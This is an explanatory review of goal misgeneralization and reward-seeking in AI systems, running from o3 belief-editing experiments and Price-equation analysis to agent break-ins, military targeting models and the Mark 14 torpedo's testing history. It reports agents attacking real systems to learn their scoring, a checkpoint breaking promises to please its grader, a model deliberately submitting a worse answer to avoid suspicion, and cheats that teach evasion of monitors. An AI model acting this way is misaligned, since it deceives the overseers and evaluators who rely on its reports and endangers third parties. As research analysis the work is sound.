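Hu and colleagues point out that punishing the cheats a monitor catches has a drawback too, because it can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They propose letting the model learn from the detected cheats, but only in a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments this also prevented cheats that the monitor couldn't detect, though they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

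### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal whether it is following the grader or the developers. To tell these apart, Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader. They used checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's model o3. The run was meant to build capabilities and had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

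The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that described what its grader and its users preferred. They did not put this information in a prompt because a model can respond to such a statement as if it were a test and choose whatever the testers seem to want. One set of documents might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer the longer for-loop. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only the preferences, not how any AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

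The parties need to disagree openly so that the model has to side with either the grader or the users. In early trials, the researchers instead taught models one party's preference at a time, and the models assumed that the other parties shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

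The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

R is how often the model's code has some feature f, such as comprehensions. In the first term, the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers the opposite. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. A model that writes comprehensions 70% of the time out of habit has a gap of 70 − 70 = 0. A model that follows the grader might have a gap of 90 − 20 = 70 points. To average over features and tasks, the researchers used a scale based on odds, on which a rise from 50% to 90% counts the same as one from 90% to nearly 99%.

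The first experiments used models deliberately trained to please one party. The method identified the right party on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Other experiments used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by altering the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 for the model it was built from. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

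The researchers compared four checkpoints of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, though the growth was strong on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

A preference for one kind of loop is harmless, so the researchers ran a second experiment about honesty. The agent needs a tool to finish a coding task, but to get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the agent made the promise and then broke it.

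| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Before it trained on any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The large change came when documents taught it that the grader valued honesty. It then nearly always kept its word, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Its honesty therefore depended on the score it expected, just as its dishonesty did. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the agent could falsify reports to a regulator.

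In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and decided to make the promise and break it.

All of this evidence comes from one training run, and most of it from short, simple tasks. The invented documents about honesty described dilemmas much like the one in the test, which probably made the effect larger than it would be for a vaguer belief about graders. Each result comes from a single round of extra training. But when the researchers repeated one setting five times with another model and largely overlapping documents, the rates differed by no more than six points.

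A bigger doubt is whether other models behave the same way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the documents may not have had their intended effect on the model. It may also be that o3's training encouraged reward-seeking and Olmo's didn't. Reinforcement learning can therefore increase reward-seeking, but the evidence doesn't yet show how often it does.

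### Habits that ride along with the score

Training can strengthen a habit that the score never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, quote Darwin's observation that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts of the animal by accident. They show that the same equation describes both cases. It is the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to track a trait's average level in a population as one generation replaces another:

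ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

For a language model, T is the average level of a trait across all the answers the model might give, and ΔT is the change in that level over one training step. The score s measures how much of the trait an answer shows, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The first term is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if the answers that became more likely tend to show more of the trait. The second term is the average effect of changes in the answers' own scores. It is zero for traits visible in the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, since training may change how the network represents them.

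An agent has ten equally likely answers to a question that comes with a hint. Five are correct, and four of those agree with the hint. One of the wrong answers also agrees with it. The trait is agreeing with the hint, and its level is 0.5. A training step that rewards only correctness multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and each wrong one by 0.8. The new level is (4 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.56. If ω is an answer's multiplier and s is 1 when the answer agrees with the hint and 0 otherwise, their covariance is the average of ω times s minus the product of their averages, or 0.56 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.06. This equals the rise in agreement, even though the reward did not depend on the hint.

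Soubki and colleagues ran a version of this with a small language model and multiple-choice sums. Each question included an answer that "another person" had suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was right. They tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

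Following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so it was reasonable for a model with weak arithmetic to learn to do so. The feedback was correct throughout, which is consistent with goal misgeneralization, but under Shah and colleagues' definition the behavior counts only if the model was capable of doing the sums.

By the same reasoning, a habit of thinking about the grader will spread if the attempts that contain it gain more probability than the rest, whether or not the thinking helped them succeed. But the Price equation is an identity that holds for any training step, so it can't forecast which habits will spread. The researchers had to carry out each step and compare the model's probabilities before and after it to calculate the covariance, so the equation is more useful for auditing a training run than for predicting one.

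### Why variety may make things worse

A toy model from Apollo Research, set out in *Physics of RL*, makes a prediction about when reward-seeking will spread. It divides attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't. The expected score in one environment, meaning one kind of task with its grader, is then

R = p · s + (1 − p) · l

Here p is the probability that an attempt reasons about reward, s is the average score of the attempts that do, and l is the average score of those that don't. The post calls l the local skill, because it reflects habits that work in one environment and may be of little use in another. Training raises p in an environment as long as s is larger than l. But training also raises l, and if the agent learns the local habits quickly, reasoning about reward stops being an advantage before it has become common.

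The variety of training environments can affect whether an agent learns habits specific to each environment or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose developers can run 100,000 attempts. If they use ten environments, the agent gets 10,000 attempts at each, which may be plenty to learn the specific habits. With 10,000 environments, it gets only ten attempts at each and learns hardly any of them. The general habit could be useful in every environment, so it may benefit from all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

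In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, as long as there are enough environments. On a log-log plot of starting probability and number of environments, the boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it loses is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments required by about the same factor each time.

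Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, replaces the toy model with a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

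This only appears to conflict with CoinRun, where moving the coin in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the agent's tendency to run right. When the coin moved, running right no longer earned the reward, so training discouraged it. No change of task discourages reward-seeking in this way, because a reward-seeker aims for whatever the new grader rewards. It loses points only when it guesses wrongly about the grader. Minimax regret training has the same limitation, because a capable reward-seeker leaves little regret for the adversary to find.

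Variety probably removes narrow proxies, such as always skipping the difficult tests. With those gone, the agent may be more likely to learn the one proxy that keeps working. Developers could add cases in which the agent expects a grader to reward one thing but the feedback favours what the developers want. But that feedback is itself a score, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that such training may only teach a reward-seeker more accurately what graders reward.

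The prediction depends on two uncertain assumptions in the toy model. Reasoning about reward has to help at the start, and it has to transfer between environments at least as well as other skills do. Careful debugging and working out what a user needs also transfer from task to task. If these score as well as thinking about the grader, a variety of environments should favour them too.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, and argues that it is far from certain any of them will arise. One reason they might not is inoculation prompting, a technique in which the training instructions openly permit a cheat. A model that uses the cheat is still acting within its instructions, so training is less likely to make it care about the score instead of the instructions.

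### Agents that wanted the marking scheme

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In an investigation published in August, METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored the exercise, more than stealing the answers.

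The incident was not a capability failure. The agents took an interest in the scoring, as reward-seekers would, but this doesn't show where the interest came from. If earlier training had rewarded agents for getting around their graders, the scoring in that training was at fault. If the training feedback had been correct, the incident would be a case of goal misgeneralization. Hu and colleagues cite it as a real-world consequence of reward hacking, but that term describes what the agents did and is compatible with either explanation.

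Investigators also have difficulty establishing what an agent was trying to do. They rely heavily on the reasoning that agents write down as they work, which can be misleading, as Anthropic found. In four incidents, its Claude models got into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic initially said that they appeared to have believed the targets were simulated.

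Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had re-run the model in the most serious incident from various points in the record, after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames reasoning that was biased towards continuing and a reckless willingness to do harm to complete the exercise. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise.

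In both companies' incidents, agents in a test attacked real systems. The investigations suggest that the OpenAI agents were largely seeking information about their scores, while the Claude models were doing their assigned task with too little regard for anything else. Researchers exposed the difference between what Claude wrote and what it did with a method close to the one used on o3. With both models, they changed what the model had reason to believe and watched whether its behaviour changed.

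### Language models at headquarters

The military also uses general-purpose models, mainly at headquarters, where they can run on large computers. Reporting on Project Maven and on the 2026 campaign against Iran describes language models assisting with targeting and planning. A language model can summarise the written reports about a location and suggest how urgent a target it is, whereas a recogniser can only label what is in an image.

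Maven's documented errors are mostly recognition errors, such as its poor results in jungle and snow. We can't infer from them how often a language model leaves something important out of a summary or ranks the wrong building first. Jon Bateman's complaint that the American government won't say whether its military AI works applies here too.

Even a clear mistake would not show that a model had the wrong goal. Suppose a military database lists a building as a barracks, but the soldiers left years ago and a clinic has moved in. A language model that puts the building near the top of a target list has handled the information competently, but the information is out of date. A human analyst using that database might well make the same mistake. The people who approve the strike may also have had time to check the listing but not done so.

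Investigators would need to know what the model received, what it produced and what its training had rewarded before they could trace such a strike to the model's goal. They could then add a recent report about the clinic to the model's input and see whether the recommendation changed. Without such evidence, there is no basis for blaming any strike in the Iran campaign on a language model's goal.

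Reward-seeking could nevertheless cause errors in this work. Suppose reviewers in training gave higher scores to target summaries that looked complete and confident. A model might learn to leave out a doubtful report about the clinic because doubts had lowered its scores. If the reviewers hadn't known about the omitted reports, this would be a specification failure, because they had rewarded the wrong thing. If they had always scored the summaries correctly, but the model learned to include only the doubts it predicted a reviewer would check, it would be goal misgeneralization. An officer would see the same confident recommendation in either case.

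## Whether the weapon and the agent fail in the same way

On the strictest definition, a failure is goal misgeneralization only if the rule, label or reward was correct, the system remained competent when conditions changed, one other goal predicts its behaviour across varied new scenes, and it could have achieved the intended goal. Checking the Patriot battery and the CoinRun agent against these four conditions is more useful than calling both brittle, which doesn't help anyone repair either of them.

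Shah and colleagues give a small, clear example of goal misgeneralization. They showed the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each dialogue the computer asked the user for both values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when there were no unknowns, it tended to ask a question anyway. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and answered 8 after the user told it. The sample dialogues were correct, and Gopher could still do the arithmetic. Its behavior is what we would expect if it had learned to ask the user something before answering.

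### Answering the questions

The first question separates specification failures from the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". Telling which occurred requires knowing what the training rewarded, and sometimes even the developers aren't sure. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had included few harmful requests, and that it had therefore learned to give informative answers to everything. But OpenAI had told the people scoring its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded advice of this kind. One of the model's developers guessed that only some of them had, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

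A low score alone doesn't answer the second question, so in their maze experiments Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored how well each agent did on ordinary levels and how well it pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels. An agent that does well on both has kept its skill. In Keys and Chests they found the proxy hard to define, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying. No distinguishing level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for no purpose.

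More capable models can also hide their competence. Højmark and colleagues cite a case Anthropic documented in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Answering the third question requires naming the other goal before looking at the new scenes, because "do exactly what it did" would otherwise fit any behaviour. The goal also has to predict what the agent does in scenes that could prove it wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the CoinRun agent as going to the place where the coin used to be, which fits its behaviour on the ordinary test levels. But when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight past that place every time it got there, as it would if its goal were to move right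 rather than to reach the coin's old position.

The fourth question, Shah and colleagues' test, is whether a little tuning would be enough. The table applies all four questions to six of the cases.

| Case | Correct rule, label or reward? | Competence survived? | One other goal fits new scenes? | Could have achieved the intended goal? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | No, the criteria were too broad | Yes | Only the written rule | Probably, with narrower criteria | Specification failure |
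| Air Force recogniser | Probably, but the data came from one angle | No | None reported | Unknown | Capability failure |
| Squad X | Probably | Unknown | Perhaps "detect people walking" | Unknown | Undecided |
| AlphaDogfight winner | Yes for the contest, no for real combat | Conditions didn't change | Untested | Probably | Specification failure, if real combat was the aim |
| CoinRun | Yes | Yes | Yes, "move right" | Very probably | Goal misgeneralization |
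| Late o3 checkpoint | Unknown | Yes | Often, "satisfy the grader" | Yes | Goal misgeneralization or specification failure |

None of the military cases clearly matches CoinRun. The rule "shoot whatever meets the criteria" predicts the Patriot's behaviour perfectly, but only because people programmed that rule into it. In the AlphaDogfight final, the winning agent fought in the simulator it had trained for, so the second and third questions hardly apply.

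General Simpson told Defense One, in a remark quoted by Military Times, that the Air Force recogniser was "confidently wrong". Its confidence isn't evidence that it had learned a different goal. Such evidence would have to show what the wrong answers had in common, and the public record has too little detail for that. Reports of Simpson's remarks don't even agree on the kind of missile. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes it as surface-to-surface, while HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes it as surface-to-air.

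Squad X is the most interesting of the military cases because the machine may have failed in the same way as the agent. According to Business Insider, it stood in the middle of a traffic circle. The Marines' success in approaching it with somersaults, a box and branches is consistent with a machine that detects only people walking upright, but also with one that was detecting nobody that day. A test in which a ninth Marine walked up to it normally would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

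The evidence on the fourth question is unusually good for the o3 checkpoint. The model nearly always kept its promise once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was capable of keeping it. Nobody outside OpenAI can answer the first question, because the scoring in the model's original training may have been flawed.

### The whole drone and its parts

The best argument that weapons can fail as the CoinRun agent did comes from judging the weapon as a whole. Suppose the bridge drone's recogniser always labels a farm's water tank as an enemy truck. The drone takes off, avoids the trees, picks a good angle and destroys the tank with its first shot. A farmer who watched this and knew nothing of the drone's components would conclude that it was very good at destroying water tanks. The drone is still competent but is attacking the wrong object.

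Alignment researchers have themselves stretched the term "goal misgeneralization" to cover classifiers. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues suggest viewing some well-known errors in image classification this way. One program for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and then called anything in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues list its intended goal as detecting wolves, its actual goal as detecting snow, and the capability it retained as "image feature detection". The bridge drone's recogniser is very nearly the same case, with trucks in place of wolves and dust in place of snow. Højmark and colleagues also put the CoinRun agent alongside a classifier that diagnosed pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray.

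A recogniser has only one job, so once it labels a water tank as a truck, it is hard to say what competence it has left. "Image feature detection" is a very weak test of competence, because almost any network that still runs responds to features of some kind. The CoinRun agent's jumping and dodging, by contrast, were skills that its designers wanted and could score separately from collecting the coin. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the two failures are difficult to disentangle in systems that learn from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, they can treat capability as roughly an understanding of how the environment works and the goal as roughly an understanding of what earns reward, a division that a recogniser lacks.

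The Patriot is further still from CoinRun, because there was no training from which it could have drawn the wrong lesson.

The whole-drone view describes the damage better, since the farmer's loss is the same whichever component failed, and a drone that reliably finds and destroys the wrong thing is more dangerous than one that crashes. But it explains the cause poorly. If the drone consists of separate modules, engineers can replace the recogniser without changing how the drone flies, and the "goal" of destroying water tanks disappears with the old part. They can't do this with the CoinRun agent, because the same network produces both its jumping and its preference for the right-hand side. When Brown and Young retrained their maze agents on a new object, much of the old preference survived. So for most present weapons "misrecognition" is the more exact word. The whole-drone view would be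 much harder to reject if a single network ran from the camera to the trigger, since there would be no separate recogniser to replace.

One can also count the operator as part of the system. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a person. If that person notices the water tank, the recogniser has failed but the drone and operator together have not. The Patriot crews show how weak this safeguard can be when the person has a minute to decide and has learned to trust the screen.

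### Two definitions, two verdicts

The answer also depends on which definition of goal misgeneralization is used. Langosco and colleagues wrote theirs for reinforcement learning and did not include the fourth question. Shah and colleagues' definition includes it, but applies to any system that learns.

If the water-tank drone learned its policy from reward and seeks out water tanks from many starting points, it meets Langosco's definition. The recogniser on its own doesn't, because it takes no actions and earns no reward.

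Under the other definition, the recogniser can show goal misgeneralization by itself, depending on how easily someone could fix it. Suppose that training it from scratch took 50,000 photographs. If 200 pictures of water tanks labelled "other" are enough to fix it, it was already capable of telling tanks from trucks, and the failure was goal misgeneralization. If the fix takes 40,000, it was a capability failure. Shah and colleagues don't give a cutoff between those numbers. Project Maven's engineers refined their algorithms in the first days of each deployment, which suggests that a little tuning sometimes helped a lot, but there are no published before-and-after figures to show how much.

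Friedl and colleagues agree with Shah on this point. Their formal definition requires the agent to remain robustly capable in the new conditions, so that its failure "is not just a capability failure".

The fourth question can mislead on its own. In the flight-booking example, Shah and colleagues count changing one of the assistant's three weights by hand as "quick tuning". By that standard the Patriot was capable of sparing the Tornado, since a programmer could have tightened the speed limits in its criteria. The Patriot still isn't a case of goal misgeneralization, because it fails the first question.

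### The drone that follows aid convoys

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, apply the term "goal misgeneralization" directly to weapons, using the definition from Shah and colleagues. Their white paper responds to a draft text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In their scenario, a surveillance drone tasked with identifying and tracking enemy movements starts to track humanitarian aid convoys, "interpreting them as 'suspicious'", which draws resources away from real threats and disrupts the relief work.

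As described, this could easily be a misclassification. A recogniser that had seen only military trucks in columns might well label a column of aid trucks as military. Colijn and Podar have a separate heading, "degradation", for systems that lose accuracy because the world has changed since training, and one of their examples is an army that changes its uniforms. A recogniser that fails on unfamiliar trucks has the same problem as one that fails on new uniforms. They also argue that regulation should target the classification algorithm, which fits an explanation based on misclassification better than one based on goals.

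Engineers could tell a recognition error from a misgeneralized goal by checking how the drone's recogniser labelled the convoys. Suppose they fly the drone past 100 aid convoys in a simulator and it follows 80 of them. They then replace the recogniser's labels with correct ones and repeat the flights. If the drone now follows only 5, the recogniser was at fault. If it follows 78, the policy is following convoys even when they are labelled "aid", and it has probably learned something like "follow columns of trucks".

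The engineers would still need to check how training scored the drone. If it earned points for every minute spent tracking any column, it did what it was rewarded for, and the reward was misspecified. If it earned points only for tracking enemy columns, but every column in training happened to be an enemy one, this would be goal misgeneralization. If the aid agency and the enemy drive the same white trucks, no amount of tuning would let the camera tell them apart, and the drone lacks the capability whatever its goal.

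Colijn and Podar's scenario for reward hacking is much easier to classify. A system is given the task of reducing the sound of gunfire, and it attacks fireworks and building sites because the measure was wrong from the start. The convoy scenario is a fair warning that a weapon could learn the wrong goal, but it is an imagined case a few lines long and isn't evidence that any weapon has done so.

### How much an observer can show

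The distinction may be hard to draw even in the lab. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization to be weak. All the examples she found were demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and testing, and none had caused real-world harm. Researchers could observe only what a system did, so they couldn't know what goal it had learned, or whether it had one. Hadshar quotes an interview in which Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, said "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal" and added that perhaps the system was just following the wrong heuristic.

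Hadshar also thought that a wrong goal would often come with a capability failure. A program that has learned to look for rulers will fail to predict which tumours are malignant, and it seems arbitrary whether to call this a wrong goal or a lack of skill.

She is right about the rulers, for the same reason that it is hard to say what competence a failed recogniser has left. But the objection was always weaker for agents that act, and later experiments have weakened it further. Brown and Young could predict most of their maze agents' choices from those agents' other choices. This doesn't show that the network contains a goal. But someone deciding whether to deploy an agent mostly needs to predict what it will do, so a goal that predicts well is useful whether or not the agent represents it internally.

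The o3 experiments go further because they changed a suspected cause, the documents the model had learned from. The late checkpoint's rate of broken promises was 9% or 87% depending on those documents, and lost competence is a very poor explanation for that difference. In another example, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The checkpoint chose to satisfy the grader, which is not a failure of arithmetic. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

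Reading a model's stated reasons is less reliable. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained the action without open reasoning about the grader. A model that suspects a test can also give the reassuring answer for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues show one deciding to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. They therefore treat reward-seeking as something a model does on particular kinds of task, not as a fixed trait.

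Hadshar's finding that nobody had come to harm may also be out of date, because the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company. But their training feedback may have been flawed, so the incident weakens her point about demonstrations more than her point about diagnosis.

### Consistent and scattered errors

A system with a wrong goal should make consistent mistakes, whereas one that has lost its competence will often make scattered ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, built a measure on this idea. They ran each model on the same question, usually at least 30 times, and split its average error into two parts:

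error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, where its average answer is right and all its error comes from variance.

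Suppose two drones each have to pick the right target from among eleven objects, and each picks a wrong one in 60% of runs. The first always makes the same mistake, the water tank. The second spreads its mistakes evenly over all ten wrong objects. Write each choice as a list of eleven numbers, with a 1 for the chosen object and 0 for the rest. The first drone's average choice is 0.4 for the target and 0.6 for the tank, while the right answer is 1 for the target and 0 for the tank, so

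bias² = (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72

The variance is the average squared distance between each run and the mean. The squared distance is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 in the 40% of runs where the drone picks the target, and 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 in the other 60%. The variance is therefore 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.48.

The second drone's average choice is 0.4 for the target and 0.06 for each of the ten other objects, so its bias² is 0.6² + 10 × 0.06² = 0.396. Every wrong choice contributes an error of 2 (1 for the target it missed and 1 for the object it picked). Both drones choose wrongly 60% of the time, so each has a total error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The second drone's variance is therefore 1.2 − 0.396 = 0.804.

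| Drone | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong object | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Spread over ten wrong objects | 0.396 | 0.804 | 1.2 | 0.67 |

Error-incoherence distinguishes the two drones even though they miss equally often. But it depends on how rare the errors are as well as on how much they resemble each other. If the first drone improved until it picked the water tank in only 10% of runs, its bias² would fall to 0.02 and its variance to 0.18, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.90. Its errors would then appear far more scattered than the second drone's, though its mistakes would all still be the same.

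Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Even among runs on the same question, the longer half was more incoherent, though about as accurate. The rarity effect doesn't explain the general pattern, because models reasoned longest on the questions they most often got wrong, where the effect should have lowered measured incoherence.

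The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent, or more so, on the hardest. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

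Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers specify badly. Bias can come from a gap between what training rewarded and what the model does, or from a gap between what people wanted and what training rewarded. They think the second gap was negligible in their tasks but worry that it could dominate elsewhere.

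*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, objects that this reads too much into a ratio. A model with very little bias and slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent, but that is no reason to expect it to be harmless or ineffective. The critique adds that the small networks were biased because they couldn't follow the procedure, not because they were inclined to do something else. One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. That seems right, and with that term readers would be much less tempted to infer that AI failures will resemble industrial accidents.

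The confusion between inability and inclination is worst when a system is thoroughly broken. Suppose a faulty drone always flies north until something stops it, then east until something stops it. In an empty courtyard, it always ends up in the north-east corner. Its variance over 30 runs is 0, so its error-incoherence is also 0. By this measure, it pursues a wrong goal more consistently than the drone that hunts water tanks.

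Starting the faulty drone from different places doesn't distinguish it from a drone that seeks the corner, because in an empty courtyard it reaches the same corner from anywhere. Changing the obstacles does. With ten different arrangements of obstacles, the faulty drone will get stuck in ten different spots, while the corner-seeker will fly round them. When the runs from all ten scenes are pooled, the corner-seeker still has a variance of 0. The faulty drone now has a bias² of 1.1 and a variance of 0.9, so its error-incoherence rises to 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a drone that never finds the target.

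Hägele and colleagues calculate bias and variance for each question and then add them up, rather than pooling in this way. A model could therefore make the same mistake each time it answers a given question, without its mistakes on different questions having anything in common. Their measure can show that an error is repeatable, but showing that one goal lies behind it, as the third question requires, means varying the scene.

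### When more skill makes things worse

The diagnosis matters because making a failing machine more competent can backfire. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that judges how good that outcome would be. Improving the predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the judgements are systematically off, better predictions only help the policy reach the wrong result more reliably.

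Something similar may happen with reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect models to discover it more readily as they understand their own situation better, even without more reinforcement learning. A model that knows more about how companies train and test models can make better guesses about its grader.

The two drones show how different the effects can be. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of a model's answers reduces the variance in proportion to the number of answers but doesn't change the bias. Actions often can't be averaged, since a drone can't take back a shot, but it can look more than once before firing. Suppose an upgrade lets each drone examine the scene 101 times, with independent errors, and then attack the object it has picked most often. The second drone will pick the target about 40 times and each of the other objects about 6 times, so it will almost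 always attack the target. The first will pick the target about 40 times and the water tank about 61 times, so the upgrade will increase how often it attacks the tank from 60% of runs to about 98%.

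## What weapons testing has learned about unfamiliar conditions

An army needs to tell the two drones apart before it sends either to war, not after a battle has made the difference obvious. Armed forces had this problem long before weapons contained neural networks.

The Mark 14 was the American Navy's main submarine torpedo when war with Japan began in December 1941. It had three separate faults, and the Navy took 21 months to find and fix them all. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, blames this mainly on inadequate testing. He relies on a television documentary for much of the wartime story, so some details may be wrong, but other histories broadly agree with his dates.

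### Two shots at an old submarine

A steel ship disturbs the earth's magnetic field around it. The Mark 14 torpedo carried a secret device, the magnetic exploder, which was meant to detect this disturbance as a proxy for a hull overhead and set off the warhead as the torpedo passed beneath the ship. Water directs such an explosion upwards, which can break the ship's keel. The torpedo also had a contact exploder, which fired when the torpedo struck something.

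The Navy tested the magnetic exploder with only two live shots, both fired at an old submarine, the L-8, in 1926, according to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*. One torpedo ran under the keel without exploding, and the other sank the target. One success in two attempts is compatible with almost any true success rate, but the Bureau of Ordnance, which developed the Navy's weapons, declared the programme a success and began production. Live shots were expensive because each one used up a torpedo, and a successful one also destroyed a ship. Tests with inert warheads cost less because the torpedo floated at the end of its run and could be recovered, but a torpedo light enough to float runs at a different depth from one full of explosive.

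The earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, and the exploder would have to work everywhere. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, says that what worked in North American waters failed in the Pacific. In some areas the exploder went off as soon as it armed itself, because it responded to the earth's field as if to a ship. In the early 1930s the Navy had tried to measure the magnetic field of the cruiser Indianapolis in a secret test at the equator, but Matthews thinks the Bureau still didn't appreciate how much conditions differed around the world. One set of measurements also could not show how often a live torpedo would explode.

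The intended target also changed. The Navy had wanted the magnetic exploder to sink battleships, whose outer hulls were filled with water or oil that absorbed the force of an ordinary hit. By the early 1930s submarines could no longer keep up with the fleet, and their main job became sinking merchant ships, which were much more fragile. Matthews argues that a contact exploder would probably have been enough to sink these, but nobody revised the requirement.

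### Blaming the crews

In the first weeks of fighting around the Philippines, American submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14 torpedoes in 45 attacks and sank three ships. Captains reported torpedoes that ran too deep, exploded early or struck a ship without exploding. In late January 1942 the Bureau sent experts to Pearl Harbor. A staff officer who was there recalled noticing that one of them had turned a torpedo's gyroscope backwards during a drill, and fixing it. The expert pointed out no faults in the crews' procedures, but his report blamed the crews.

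The Bureau had some reason to distrust captains' reports. According to Defense Media Network, captains claimed 211 sinkings in 1942 from 1,442 torpedoes of all types, but a postwar review of Japanese records confirmed only 109. A crew that mistakes a near miss for a sinking can also blame the torpedo for a miss caused by bad aim. The Bureau therefore had good reason to run a controlled test, but it didn't run one.

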